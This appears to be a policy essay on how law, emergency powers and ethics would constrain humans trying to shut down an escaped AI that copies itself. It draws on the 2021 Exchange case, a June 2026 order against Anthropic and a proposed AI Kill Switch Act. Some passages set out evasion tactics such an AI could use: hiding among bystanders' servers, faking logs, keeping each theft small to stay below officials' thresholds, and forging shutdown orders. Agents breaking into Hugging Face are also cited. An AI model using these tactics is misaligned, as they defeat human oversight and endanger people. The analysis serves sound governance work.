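The 2021 attacks on Microsoft Exchange Server, email software that many organisations run on their own machines, give some idea of the delays involved. In January and February, hacking groups exploited previously unknown flaws in the software and left behind web shells, small programs that let an intruder control a server remotely. Microsoft made the attacks public on March 2, as CyberScoop's *With court order, FBI removes hundreds of Exchange Server web shells* recounts, and many other criminals then exploited the same flaws.

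| Date in 2021 | Event | Days since disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| March 2 | Microsoft discloses the attacks | 0 |
| March 10 | The FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency publish a joint advisory | 8 |
| End of March | Hundreds of web shells remain on servers in the United States | About 29 |
| April 13 | The FBI removes web shells with a court's permission | 42 |

The last three entries come from an FBI notice. The Hill's *FBI launches operation to remove malware from computers in US* reported that a federal court in Texas authorised the FBI's operation. Agents disabled the web shell on each server by sending a command through the hackers' own backdoor. The owners did not know in advance, and the agents tried to notify them afterwards. According to PubKGroup, this was the first known operation of its kind. A private security firm that sent the same commands without permission would have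 risked prosecution.

The operation did not solve the whole problem. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Texas, warned in *Justice Department announces court-authorized effort to disrupt exploitation of Microsoft Exchange Server* that owners might still have to patch the software and expel hackers from their networks.

The law caused only part of the 42-day delay. For the first few weeks, officials relied mainly on owners to clean up their own servers, which was cheaper and less intrusive than entering them. A better estimate of the delay from the legal process is the two weeks from the end of March, when hundreds of web shells remained despite the warnings, to April 13. That period probably also included some technical preparation, and a second operation might go faster now that there is a precedent. Still, the hackers had been using the same servers since at least February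 without needing legal approval, and two weeks could be a very long delay if an AI were copying itself.

### What a delay costs

How much the delay matters depends on what the AI does with the time. Suppose the number of its copies doubles every *τ* hours, and a legal procedure takes *D* hours. During the procedure, the number of copies is then multiplied by

2^(*D*/*τ*)

If *τ* is 12 hours, a day's delay leaves 4 times as many copies and a week's delay leaves 16,384 times as many. The 12-hour figure is an illustration, not an estimate of what any existing AI could do.

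In this model, cutting the week to three and a half days lowers the factor from 16,384 to 128. Legal delay also multiplies the copies that accumulated during earlier delays. If responders take four days to notice a single escaped copy, they face 256 copies even if they ignore the law, and 1,024 if they spend another day getting a warrant.

The growth has to stop when the AI runs out of computers it can use. If it had access to enough hardware for 5,000 copies, it would fill that hardware in just over six days, and further delay would add no more copies. Applied to the 42 days of the Exchange case, the formula gives about 2 followed by 25 zeros, far more copies than the world has computers. The formula is therefore useful only for the early days of an escape. The length of that period depends on how much suitable hardware the AI can reach, which may be little for a large model that needs specialised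 chips.

Other people can also act while the court deliberates. Suppose owners who have heard a public warning remove a quarter of the copies after each doubling. The number of copies then grows by half every 12 hours, and a week's delay multiplies it by about 292. If they remove half, the number stays constant. A warning that owners can act on without permission might therefore do more good than a faster warrant, at least when the owners are competent and willing.

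Delay also increases harms other than copying. The agent in the Brown paper stays in one data center, but each week of delay gives it time for more break-ins and payments. If it breaks into organisations at a steady rate, doubling the delay roughly doubles the harm, which is bad but much less alarming than exponential growth.

Law need not cause any delay when a developer shuts down an AI on its own computers. Axios reports that OpenAI wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which would stop its agents without a human decision. Once a copy of the AI reaches someone else's server, the delay can increase from seconds to days.

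### Sheltering behind the rules

So far the delay has been a fixed number, but an AI could choose where to run partly by how long people would need to remove it. Laws are public so that the people who live under them can know what is required, and an AI can read them too. An AI that doesn't intend to follow a law may still use it to predict what its opponents will do.

A lawful owner can protect an AI from being shut down. The agent in the Brown paper creates credentials under a real firm's billing relationship, so its activity looks like an ordinary customer's. Cutting it off means interfering with a business that has contracts and rights and may sincerely deny that anything is wrong. The risk to innocent bystanders also protects an AI. If it runs on a machine that also holds a hospital's records, responders must find a way to stop it without harming patients, and a judge may want to hear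 how they plan to do that. If the response crosses a border, responders must also deal with a second government, which may be slow, hostile or unconvinced by the evidence.

Criminals have long used all of these shelters, and the law has adapted to some of them. For example, the 2016 change to Rule 41 also lets a judge authorise a remote search when someone has used technology to conceal where a computer is. This helps agents who don't know which judge to ask, but it doesn't give them any authority abroad.

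Sheltering also restricts the AI. To pass for an ordinary customer, it has to pay its bills and avoid traffic that would alarm the data center. If it hides on a bystander's server, it loses its legal protection as soon as the owner finds out and invites the responders in. If the law makes one kind of hiding place especially attractive, responders can agree in advance with hospitals or data center operators on what to do.

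Knowing the law also doesn't let the AI predict exactly what will happen. In the containment game, responders who had to announce a single response did much worse than those who could choose at random. An AI can learn from a warrant requirement what agents must do before they enter a server, but not which server they will enter or when. In 2021, the agents gave the owners no advance notice. Predictability hurts responders more when the law requires a hearing first, because the AI might learn of the hearing from its host's email and leave.

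### What the procedures protect

Many legal steps exist because officials make mistakes. Perez compares AI shutdowns to the red stop button beside an escalator, which anyone may press without permission. An unnecessary stop can injure riders, but people may also fail to press the button when they should. In February 2026, riders at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, passed a man caught at the bottom of an escalator for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped it. He died ten days later. No legal procedure prevented the riders from pressing the button, so removing the need for permission does not guarantee a quick response.

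A mistaken AI shutdown could be expensive. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns that the sudden loss of a model could disrupt the businesses that rely on it. This is a vendor's opinion, but the US government's dispute with Anthropic in June 2026 gives a small example. Perez recounts that the government ordered the company to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and full access did not return until 19 days after the order.

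The government issued the order because of a demonstrated method of bypassing the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, and that other public models had comparable capabilities. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process "grounded in technical facts". The government disclosed no specific national-security finding, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the order was a mistake. A hearing could have tested both sides' claims, but the models would have stayed available in the meantime.

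Such a review is worth the delay only if the alarm is likely enough to be false. Suppose an unnecessary shutdown costs $10 million, a review would catch nine out of ten false alarms, and the delay would cost $200 million if the alarm were real. The review is then worthwhile if the chance of a real alarm is below about 4 percent. If the delay would cost $2 billion, the threshold falls to about 0.4 percent. Using the same procedure for every alarm would therefore probably be too slow for some and too hasty for others.

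Checks on a shutdown order can also protect people from the AI. Colgan and colleagues warn that the AI might compromise the computer systems used to send the order. If a single unverified message could switch off a data center, an AI might forge one to disable the systems defending against it. A utility that calls back to confirm the order loses a few minutes but removes an easy method of attack.

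Lawful orders may also be easier to enforce. A data center manager who cuts off a paying customer at an official's request could face a lawsuit if the official is wrong. A court order settles whom she should obey and gives her a defence. Without one, her company's lawyers might take longer to approve the cutoff than a judge would take to order it.

The events of June 2026 give only mixed support to this argument. Anthropic complied with an order whose legal basis the government did not state. OpenAI protested but delayed a model at the government's request, even though its agreements with the government were voluntary. Both are large companies that presumably had a lot to lose from a fight with Washington. An obscure hosting firm might be more willing to ignore an informal request about one of its tenants, and an escaped AI would have good reason to prefer such a firm.

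Officials could shorten some of these delays without giving up the checks. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommends that the US government write plans for specific AI emergencies, hold regular drills and settle which agency is responsible for what. If officials had already drafted an order and knew which court to call, a judge could spend the first hour on the evidence instead of on whether the court had the power to act.

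## How emergencies loosen legal limits

Most legal systems provide emergency powers, which let officials skip or shorten ordinary rules for a limited time when those rules would be too slow. If these powers worked perfectly, the law would restrict people less as an AI became more dangerous.

The government's response to an emergency usually proceeds in steps. Suppose the model that escaped to the dental supplier's server in Ohio has since spread to thousands of other machines. Somebody first has to recognise that the break-ins are connected and that an AI is behind them. A president or governor then declares an emergency, which activates powers that the legislature delegated in advance, such as taking over equipment. Officials can then skip some usual procedures, such as a hearing. Courts and legislators review the decisions later and may reverse them.

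An emergency declaration speeds up only the actions that follow it. It doesn't help anyone notice the AI or let a government do what it physically can't.

### Powers that already exist

| Source of the power | Condition | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| National Emergencies Act (United States, 1976) | The President declares a national emergency | Use of emergency powers in other statutes |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act, or IEEPA (United States, 1977) | A declared emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad | Blocking transactions that involve foreign interests |
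| Section 706 of the Communications Act (United States, 1934) | For wire communication, a war or threat of war | Closing or taking over communication facilities |
| Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights | A public emergency that "threatens the life of the nation" | Suspending some human rights |
| Plea of necessity in international law | A grave and imminent peril that a state can avert in no other way | Breaking a duty to another state |

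The National Emergencies Act does not define an emergency. The President must name the statutes he intends to use, and more than a hundred contain powers he can invoke. The declaration lapses after a year unless he renews it. Congress can pass a resolution to end it sooner, but he can veto the resolution, and Congress then needs a two-thirds vote in both houses to override him.

Few of these powers fit an escaped AI. IEEPA covers threats that come wholly or largely from abroad, so it would probably not apply to an American company's model on a server in Ohio. Section 706 predates the internet by decades, and it isn't clear whether a data center counts as a facility for wire communication.

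Article 4 of the Covenant lets a state suspend certain rights as far as an emergency strictly requires. These include privacy, but not the right to life or the ban on torture. A government could therefore search homes for hidden servers with fewer safeguards than usual, but could not arbitrarily kill the people who host them.

The plea of necessity matters when the server is in another country, such as Serbia. American agents who entered a Serbian machine without permission would breach a duty to Serbia, and the United States could answer that it had no other way to protect an essential interest. A loose precedent dates from 1967, when Britain bombed the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker aground off Cornwall outside British waters, to burn its leaking oil, and no state protested. But a state can't plead necessity if it contributed to the danger, and Serbia might well argue that the United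 States had done so by letting the company run the AI without proper safeguards.

Governments also usually have to announce that they are using emergency powers. The President has to publish the declaration, and a state that suspends rights under the Covenant has to proclaim the emergency and notify other states. This protects citizens, but an AI that reads the news would learn that the government was about to act and could relocate or act sooner.

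### Whether law restrains a frightened government

Legal scholars disagree about how much such conditions matter in a real crisis. Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who later joined the Nazi party, argued in *Political Theology* (1922) that nobody can define in advance what an emergency is or what it will require. In his view, the true sovereign is whoever decides that normal rules no longer apply.

In *The Executive Unbound* (2011), the American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule give a more practical version of this argument. They argue that judges and legislators defer to the president during a crisis because they lack the information and speed to check him, and that public opinion and politics restrain him far more than statutes do. If they are right, the claim that humans will keep to their rules is weakest for the president in a grave emergency.

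Oren Gross accepts in *Chaos and Rules* (2003) that officials may sometimes have to break the law. He wants them to do so openly and let the public decide whether to forgive or punish them, rather than stretch the law to cover what they do. Under his proposal, an FBI agent who deleted the Ohio copy without a warrant would announce it the next day and face the consequences. David Dyzenhaus, in *The Constitution of Law* (2006), thinks officials can stay bound by law during an emergency if legislators and judges design procedures for it. He particularly fears procedures that look like legal checks but let officials do as they please.

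The U.S. Supreme Court has allowed some emergency measures and blocked others. In 1944, it upheld the conviction of Fred Korematsu for defying the wartime removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills. The Court ruled against him within two months, and he gave them back. In February 2026, it struck down tariffs that the Trump administration had imposed under emergency powers. Courts can evidently stop a president, but two months is a long time when the opponent is an AI that copies itself.

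About nine in ten constitutions contain emergency provisions. In *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (2022), the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt compared countries after natural disasters of similar severity and found that more people died where the constitution gave the executive more emergency power. Basic rights also suffered more where it was easier to declare an emergency. Bjørnskov and Voigt think the most likely explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power.

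This counts against assuming that a government with fewer limits responds better. However, the comparison can't fully separate the effect of emergency powers from that of bad government, since badly governed countries may write stronger powers into their constitutions. Speed may also matter more against an AI than against a flood, because an AI could exploit slow officials.

The scholars' dispute is mostly about governments, but private firms would handle much of the response to an AI. A president who ignores a statute has lawyers, soldiers and supporters behind him, while a security engineer who breaks into the dental supplier's server has none of these and could go to prison. Even if Posner and Vermeule are right about presidents, the law may still restrain engineers at private firms.

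### Eighteen days in June 2026

The June 2026 order against Anthropic took two leading AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline within hours, and the government issued it without declaring an emergency. Security researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way past the models' guardrails. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the findings to the Treasury Secretary. A 24-hour scramble followed, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026).

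In the end, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person access to the two models, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

| Date in June 2026 | Event | Days since the letter |
|---|---|---|
| 12, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time | The letter reaches Anthropic | 0 |
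| 12, within hours | Both models go dark worldwide | 0 |
| 23 | An Anthropic customer sues the government | 11 |
| 26 | A second letter exempts some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees, for Mythos 5 only | 14 |
| 30 | Public access to Fable 5 returns | 18 |

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the time of the letter, and *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, gives the terms of the second letter.

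The government used an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells a company that it needs an export license for a particular activity. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department has regularly sent such letters to firms that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China. A letter takes effect at once, without public consultation. Congress had delegated this power in a permanent 2018 statute, so officials could act without declaring an emergency.

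The order took effect quickly partly because the legal tool was fast, and partly because one firm, Anthropic, could carry it out alone. Customers reached both models over the internet and never held the weights, so once Anthropic closed access, nobody else had to act.

Anthropic was also willing to obey the order, and did so within hours. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, says the company had earlier refused the administration's request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. If so, it may have obeyed the order because violating export controls can bring prison sentences.

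These advantages would disappear if an AI escaped. Officials could send the same letter to the developer of the model in Ohio, but that firm would no longer control the copy. They would have to find the dental supplier and every other host, some of which might be abroad, hostile or unaware that they were running anything unusual. The June order shows that the government can stop a company from offering a product, but it provides little evidence about stopping an AI that resists, since neither model had escaped or tried to.

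### Doubts about the order

Lawyers doubted that the order was lawful. Export law traditionally governs goods, software and technical information that leave the country or pass to a foreigner. When a foreign customer types a question into a model on an American server, the customer receives an answer, but the model stays on the server. Mayer Brown points to three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the Commerce Department did not treat remote access to software as an export. The House had also passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

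According to Mayer Brown, the letter relied on two provisions. One lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other covers exports that could reach military intelligence services in countries of concern, including China and Russia. The firm sees a factual basis for worrying about such services, but says that applying this provision to every foreigner in the world is unprecedented.

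Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued, argued that no statute supported the order. It invoked the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. Rozenshtein calls the legal framework "facially plausible" but finds the facts unclear.

The two sides dispute the facts that determine whether the response was proportionate. Sacks said the flaw could make a cyber weapon work, whereas Anthropic said it exposed only minor vulnerabilities. Rozenshtein adds that barring Anthropic's foreign employees might have kept out some of the researchers who could fix the problem. The government's motives were also harder to judge because the Pentagon had earlier labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, after the company sought limits on how the military could use its models.

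These doubts did not delay the order. Anthropic complied first, the customer sued eleven days later, and the first relief came in another letter from Lutnick. This is close to what Posner and Vermeule would predict. But compliance depended on Anthropic's general respect for legal orders, and if a government often issued doubtful ones, companies might consult their lawyers before complying.

### Laws written for AI shutdowns

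A bill before Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would replace such improvised tools with a specific power. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Any one of four events would qualify:

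- someone or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system's unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- the system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

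Only the second event requires harm. An AI that hid its actions from its monitors would meet the conditions even if it had hurt nobody. But the incident must have occurred, so the Secretary could not use this power on a credible warning alone.

The order would have to be proportionate. The Secretary could tell the company to suspend one account, end user access or shut down the whole system. Under the bill, the department would also consider requiring gentler options, such as slowing a system down, disabling a single capability or moving customers to an earlier version. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, which would not suspend the order, and could petition a federal appeals court within 60 days. Ignoring an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

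The bill covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power. It applies to operators that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Anadolu Agency explains that the company would carry out the order itself, and the government would not have its own switch.

Under these limits, the bill would probably not cover the mid-sized firm in the Brown University paper because the firm would earn too little, although it could perhaps stop the agent. The developer of the firm's model might be large enough to be covered, but could not stop the agent. The department could narrow this gap, since the bill requires it to update both definitions every year.

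The bill also may not have covered the incident that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test, with an unreleased OpenAI model, and that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing. Lawyers could argue that a test ends when the agents leave the test environment. But if an emergency law leaves that question open, they may end up arguing about it during an emergency.

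A further weakness is that companies would have 15 days to report an incident. The AI in the earlier copying example filled all the hardware it could reach in just over six days, so it could have held that hardware for more than a week before the report was due.

In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that the government could use such a law quickly enough to stop a cyber intrusion and thinks misuse is far more likely. In late November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, though Lieu wanted a vote by the end of the year. Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, but in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects divided government to leave the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain.

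California may act sooner. On November 18, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations from a state report prepared with advice from a group of experts. His announcement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), lists a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Companies would have to develop shutdown procedures in advance, and the procedures would have to be verified. The state could also limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI.

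CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the shutdown power would apply when a company refused to contain its system. Companies would have to report most safety incidents within 48 hours instead of the current 15 days, and imminent catastrophic risks within 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026). At the doubling rate in the copying example, an AI would have four times as many copies after 48 hours as after 24.

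These are proposals that legislators still have to turn into bills. *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, adds that a shutdown order would stay in force during a court appeal. It also says the state's report acknowledges that models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable. That is the situation in Ohio, where a faster order to the developer would not help.

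The European Commission already has some of these powers under the EU AI Act. If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose AI model to reduce the risk. It can also require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider normally gets at least ten working days to respond first, although the Commission can skip this in urgent cases. Withdrawing a model from the European market would still leave it running elsewhere.

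### Setting limits in advance

Many state laws let a governor who has declared a disaster suspend regulations, restrict movement and commandeer private property. Legislators wrote these laws with floods, fires and enemy attacks in mind, but often defined disasters broadly enough to include almost any man-made event. Emergency powers can also outlast the emergency. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that legislators should limit AI emergency powers before anyone is tempted to abuse them.

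During the COVID-19 pandemic, courts and voters limited governors' emergency powers only after governors had used them. Michigan's Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that had let governors extend emergencies indefinitely. In 2021, Pennsylvania voters capped emergency declarations at 21 days unless the legislature extends them.

The institute would require an objective trigger, such as a finding by a technical body independent of the company involved. A laboratory's internal warning would not be enough without outside scrutiny. A declaration would lapse unless the legislature approved it within a set period, such as 14 days, and every renewal would need new evidence. Legislators would also specify which powers apply to AI and exclude the most sweeping ones, including commandeering property.

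The time limits seem unlikely to hinder a response much, because a governor could still act during the first hours. The trigger could cause more delay. If an AI hid its actions well, an independent body might need days to confirm what the company's engineers already suspected. Excluding the power to commandeer property might also deny officials the power they needed most if a data center's owner refused to cooperate.

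Rasser proposes a compromise for threats from new models. A federal agency would have 72 hours to check a specific claim, could then issue a temporary order, and would have to publish a written decision within 30 days. A minor flaw might lead only to a patch and closer monitoring. He thinks 72 hours would be enough because the agency would already have tested the model before its release. The agency couldn't rely on those tests if someone had secretly altered the model.

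### Working out who is attacking

Even unlimited powers are of little use to a government that doesn't know whom to use them against. RAND tested this problem in an exercise called Robot Insurgency, described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). RAND ran it four times, with a total of 50 participants playing the president's senior national security advisers. Seventeen of them were current or former government officials.

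In the first round, a cyberattack had turned vehicles, drones and robots against people and disrupted water and power systems. Twenty-six people had died in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second round, set a week later, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories.

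In all four runs, the response depended on who the participants thought was behind the attack. If they blamed China, they saw an act of war and wanted to deter further moves, for example against Taiwan. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. The United States could hardly do both, since preparing for war with China would make cooperation very difficult. Emergency powers would not have resolved this, because even with authority for either response, the president might not have known which to choose.

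The participants did find some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, so a government could begin them before identifying its opponent. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centers that the attacker might control, and planning how to disable dangerous robots.

Law played a small part in these discussions. In two of the runs, participants raised security and civil rights concerns about building shutdown switches into many products. They worried more that the government lacked the means to shut down the right systems. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible if a rogue AI had spread so widely. Participants also wanted rules of engagement for fighting an AI, which suggests they expected to need some rules even then.

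The exercise is weak evidence that law would stop mattering in a real crisis. It lasted two hours, and its designers wanted to learn what information, capabilities and plans officials would need. Nobody playing an adviser risked a lawsuit or had to persuade a utility's lawyers. The exercise is stronger evidence that attribution would be difficult, because that problem appeared in every run, even though one of the two possible opponents was no longer in doubt by the second round.

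### How severe an incident must be

People disagree widely about when legal limits would give way. Colgan and colleagues think officials might quickly disregard legal obstacles if civilisation were in danger, while Salib and Goldstein expect law to have some effect even in quite dire conflicts. Both could be right if different actors respond differently, for example if a presidential adviser thinks about using the army while a hosting firm thinks about its contract.

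Whether a government acts in an emergency also depends on whom the action would affect, not just on how severe the threat is. In June 2026, the government acted over a flaw that researchers had demonstrated, without waiting for an attack. It could do so because the target was one known company and the action mostly affected that company and its customers. Switching off a hospital's computers to remove an AI would probably require much stronger evidence, even if the AI were more dangerous.

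A simple model shows how these considerations interact. Suppose officials will take an emergency measure only if

*p* × *H* > *C*

where *p* is the probability they give to the threat being real, *H* is the harm the measure would then prevent, and *C* is what the measure costs. If cutting off a data center costs $50 million and would prevent $1 billion in harm, they act once they are more than 5 percent sure. If the harm looks like only $100 million, they need to be more than 50 percent sure.

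An AI that understood this could try to stay below the level at which officials act. It could hide, which lowers *p*. It could keep each theft small, which lowers the *H* that officials see. Or it could run on machines that other people depend on, which raises *C*. The agent in the Brown paper hides its actions with false logs, and its disguised consulting fees might be a way to keep each theft small.

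The Kill Switch Act would make the second method less useful, since three of its four triggers require no damage. Hiding would be a trigger, but officials could respond to it only after discovering it. A law triggered only by deaths or losses would be easier to exploit. An AI that caused $5 million in damage a month would take 20 months to reach $100 million, even if officials added all the incidents together.

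Staying below the threshold also restrains the AI. It must give up large thefts, open attacks and rapid copying, so it has to behave to some extent as if the law applied to it. An AI that held back only until it was strong enough to act openly would be more dangerous to people.

Emergency powers help only if officials receive them while a response can still work. Suppose they gain these powers when there are *E* copies of the AI, and can no longer contain it once there are *N*. If the number of copies doubles every *τ* hours, they have

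*τ* × log₂(*N*/*E*)

hours to act. With a doubling time of 12 hours, an emergency declared at 1,000 copies and a point of no return at 16,000, they have 48 hours. Declaring it at 250 copies would give them 72. If *E* is larger than *N*, the law gives way only after the contest is lost.

A lower threshold would also mean more false alarms. In this example, dividing the threshold by four lets officials act only one day sooner, and on much thinner evidence. That may be worthwhile for measures they can undo, such as suspending a customer's account for 72 hours, but it is harder to justify for destroying a data center.

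## Ethical limits and the measures left when law is set aside

A government can suspend a law in an emergency without changing anyone's mind about what is right. A president with every legal power she wants may still refuse to order something that would kill innocent people, and if she does give the order, the engineers and soldiers under her may refuse to carry it out.

Imagine an AI that has spread through the data centers of one region and is about to sabotage water treatment plants across the country, which would kill 50,000 people. Engineers could cut the region's electricity for two weeks, long enough for the data centers' generators to run out of fuel. The blackout would have an 80 percent chance of stopping the AI, so it would save 40,000 people on average. But it would also kill about 2,000 bystanders, mostly patients who depend on medical equipment at home and old people without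 heating. May the president order it?

### What moral theories allow

Someone who only counted lives would order the blackout. The American philosopher Robert Nozick rejected this reasoning in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He thought that people's rights are side constraints, which limit how anyone may pursue a goal even when violating them would serve it. Essential Scholars (2022), a series of introductions to political thinkers, explains that Nozick believed people can give their lives meaning by shaping them according to a plan of their own, and that using one person as a means to other people's ends disregards this capacity. On this view, the president may not sacrifice the 2,000 to save the 40,000, because each of the 2,000 has only one life and gains nothing from the exchange.

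Yet the blackout does not obviously use anyone, since it would work equally well if no patients lived in the region. Torturing a child to make her father give up the AI's passwords does use her, because the plan works only through her suffering, and Nozick's theory clearly counts against it. He left open whether a defender may harm bystanders who are in the way, such as innocent people tied to the front of an attacker's tank, and whether side constraints still hold when the alternative is a catastrophe.

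In *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011), the philosopher Richard Arneson objects that Nozick conflates "to some extent" with "entirely". A person could accept that the patients' rights matter a great deal and still think that 40,000 lives outweigh them.

Just war theory, a long tradition about when and how people may fight, treats deaths that an attacker intends differently from deaths he only foresees. Soldiers may not aim at civilians, but they may attack a military target knowing that some civilians will die, provided the expected harm is not out of proportion to the military advantage and no less harmful method would work. The president could probably defend the blackout on these grounds, since its target is the AI and it would save 20 people for each one it killed. But she would have to cut off only the data centers and their fuel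 if that would work as well.

The principle of proportionality sets no numerical threshold. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, proposes a similar rough rule for AI emergencies, under which officials should restrict critical infrastructure only when the incident would do about as much damage as the restriction. The blackout easily meets this standard, but shutting down power and industry across whole countries would be much harder to justify. Gruetzemacher expects such a shutdown to interrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people, and would reserve it for cases in which humans are about to lose power over their own future.

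Michael Walzer, an American political theorist, argues in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that a country may kill civilians on purpose only in a "supreme emergency", when the danger is imminent, threatens something as grave as the enslavement of a people, and cannot be averted in any other way. Britain may have been in this position in 1940 and 1941, when it faced Nazi Germany almost alone and its bombers were too inaccurate to hit anything much smaller than a city. Walzer condemns the raids on German cities after the Soviet Union and the United States had joined the war, because Britain then had other ways to win.

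By Walzer's standard, the attack on the water supply is terrible but not a supreme emergency, because the country would survive it. So the president may not order the torture, while the blackout still depends on whether it is proportionate. An AI that was about to kill or subjugate everyone would meet the standard. Even then, he thinks officials who deliberately kill innocent people to prevent a disaster are guilty of a wrong.

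### Where a prohibition gives way

Deontology is the view that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best consequences. Threshold deontology adds that such a prohibition no longer applies once enough is at stake. As Alexander (2000) describes the position in *Deontology at the Threshold*, nobody may kill or torture an innocent person to save two or three others, but doing so becomes permissible or even mandatory if it would save a large enough number.

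The legal philosopher Larry Alexander objects that any such number is arbitrary. The president may order the blackout if she must save at least ten people for each bystander killed, but not if she must save at least 50. *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018) summarizes his worry as the charge that thresholds are "hopelessly ad hoc and arbitrary" and that deontologists add them only to escape devastating counterexamples.

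A threshold could be real without being exact, though, just as some men are bald even though nobody can say how many hairs a man must lose to become bald. This analogy accounts for the blur, but it gives no reason to believe that a threshold exists. In a philosophy thesis, Cook defends the related claim that a theory with thresholds is still deontological, because its prohibitions come first. A president who held such a theory would refuse by default to kill bystanders and would need an overwhelming reason to do it, whereas one who only counted lives would order a blackout that killed 2,000 people to save 2,001.

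With AI, uncertainty about the danger probably matters more than the exact ratio. If the ratio is ten, the blackout has to save 20,000 people on average. But if officials fear that the AI will kill all eight billion humans, the blackout meets that threshold with a one in 400,000 chance of preventing this. Nobody can estimate an AI's intentions that precisely, and anyone worried enough about extinction could use the same arithmetic to justify almost anything. Walzer's requirement that the danger be imminent rules out this reasoning. Gruetzemacher likewise wants extremely high confidence before officials shut down critical infrastructure everywhere, but concedes that they may not be able to get it quickly.

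### A limit on means or a harder goal

Responders often refuse to kill bystanders because doing so would defeat their own goal. In those cases the refusal isn't a side constraint, which is a limit on actions that would otherwise serve the goal. Police who have surrounded a bank robber and his hostages could defeat him by blowing up the bank, but few people would say that ethics handicaps the police, because they came to save the hostages. The robber has an easier task because he only wants to get away, and he can succeed whether or not the hostages live.

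Refusing to order the blackout can be either kind of refusal, depending on how many people the AI threatens. If it threatens 50,000, the blackout saves 40,000 on average and kills 2,000, for a net gain of 38,000 lives. A president who refuses gives up those lives to respect a limit on what she may do, which is a real handicap in method. If the AI threatens only 2,000 people, the blackout saves 1,600 on average and kills 2,000. She would then refuse even if she had no scruples about means, because the blackout would defeat her purpose.

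When the humans' own goal rules out the blackout, moral restraint does not weaken them, but the AI still has an advantage. It can kill bystanders without losing anything it values, and it can hide among people its opponents want to protect. Humans could escape this disadvantage only if they stopped caring about those people. An army that stopped the AI by killing everyone in the region would have failed to protect the people it was there to defend.

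Whether a refusal is a limit on means or part of the goal also depends on whose lives count. Many of the people killed by a drastic measure might live abroad. If an American president refuses to harm them, someone who thinks her job is to protect Americans would see a limit on means, while someone who thinks she should protect everybody would see her refusal as part of the goal.

### Whether humans could match an AI's strategy

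In noughts and crosses, the second player has no sure way to win. If the second player had one, the first player could make any opening move and then use the same method, since an extra mark on the board never hurts. This is called a strategy-stealing argument, and it depends on both players being allowed the same moves.

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano applies the idea to AI. The assumption is that for any strategy a misaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans, helped by AI systems that do what they want, has an analogous strategy that would gain them a similar amount of "flexible influence". This means resources and power that they can later use for any purpose they choose. Christiano offers this as an assumption for the sake of argument, and treats making it true as a research goal.

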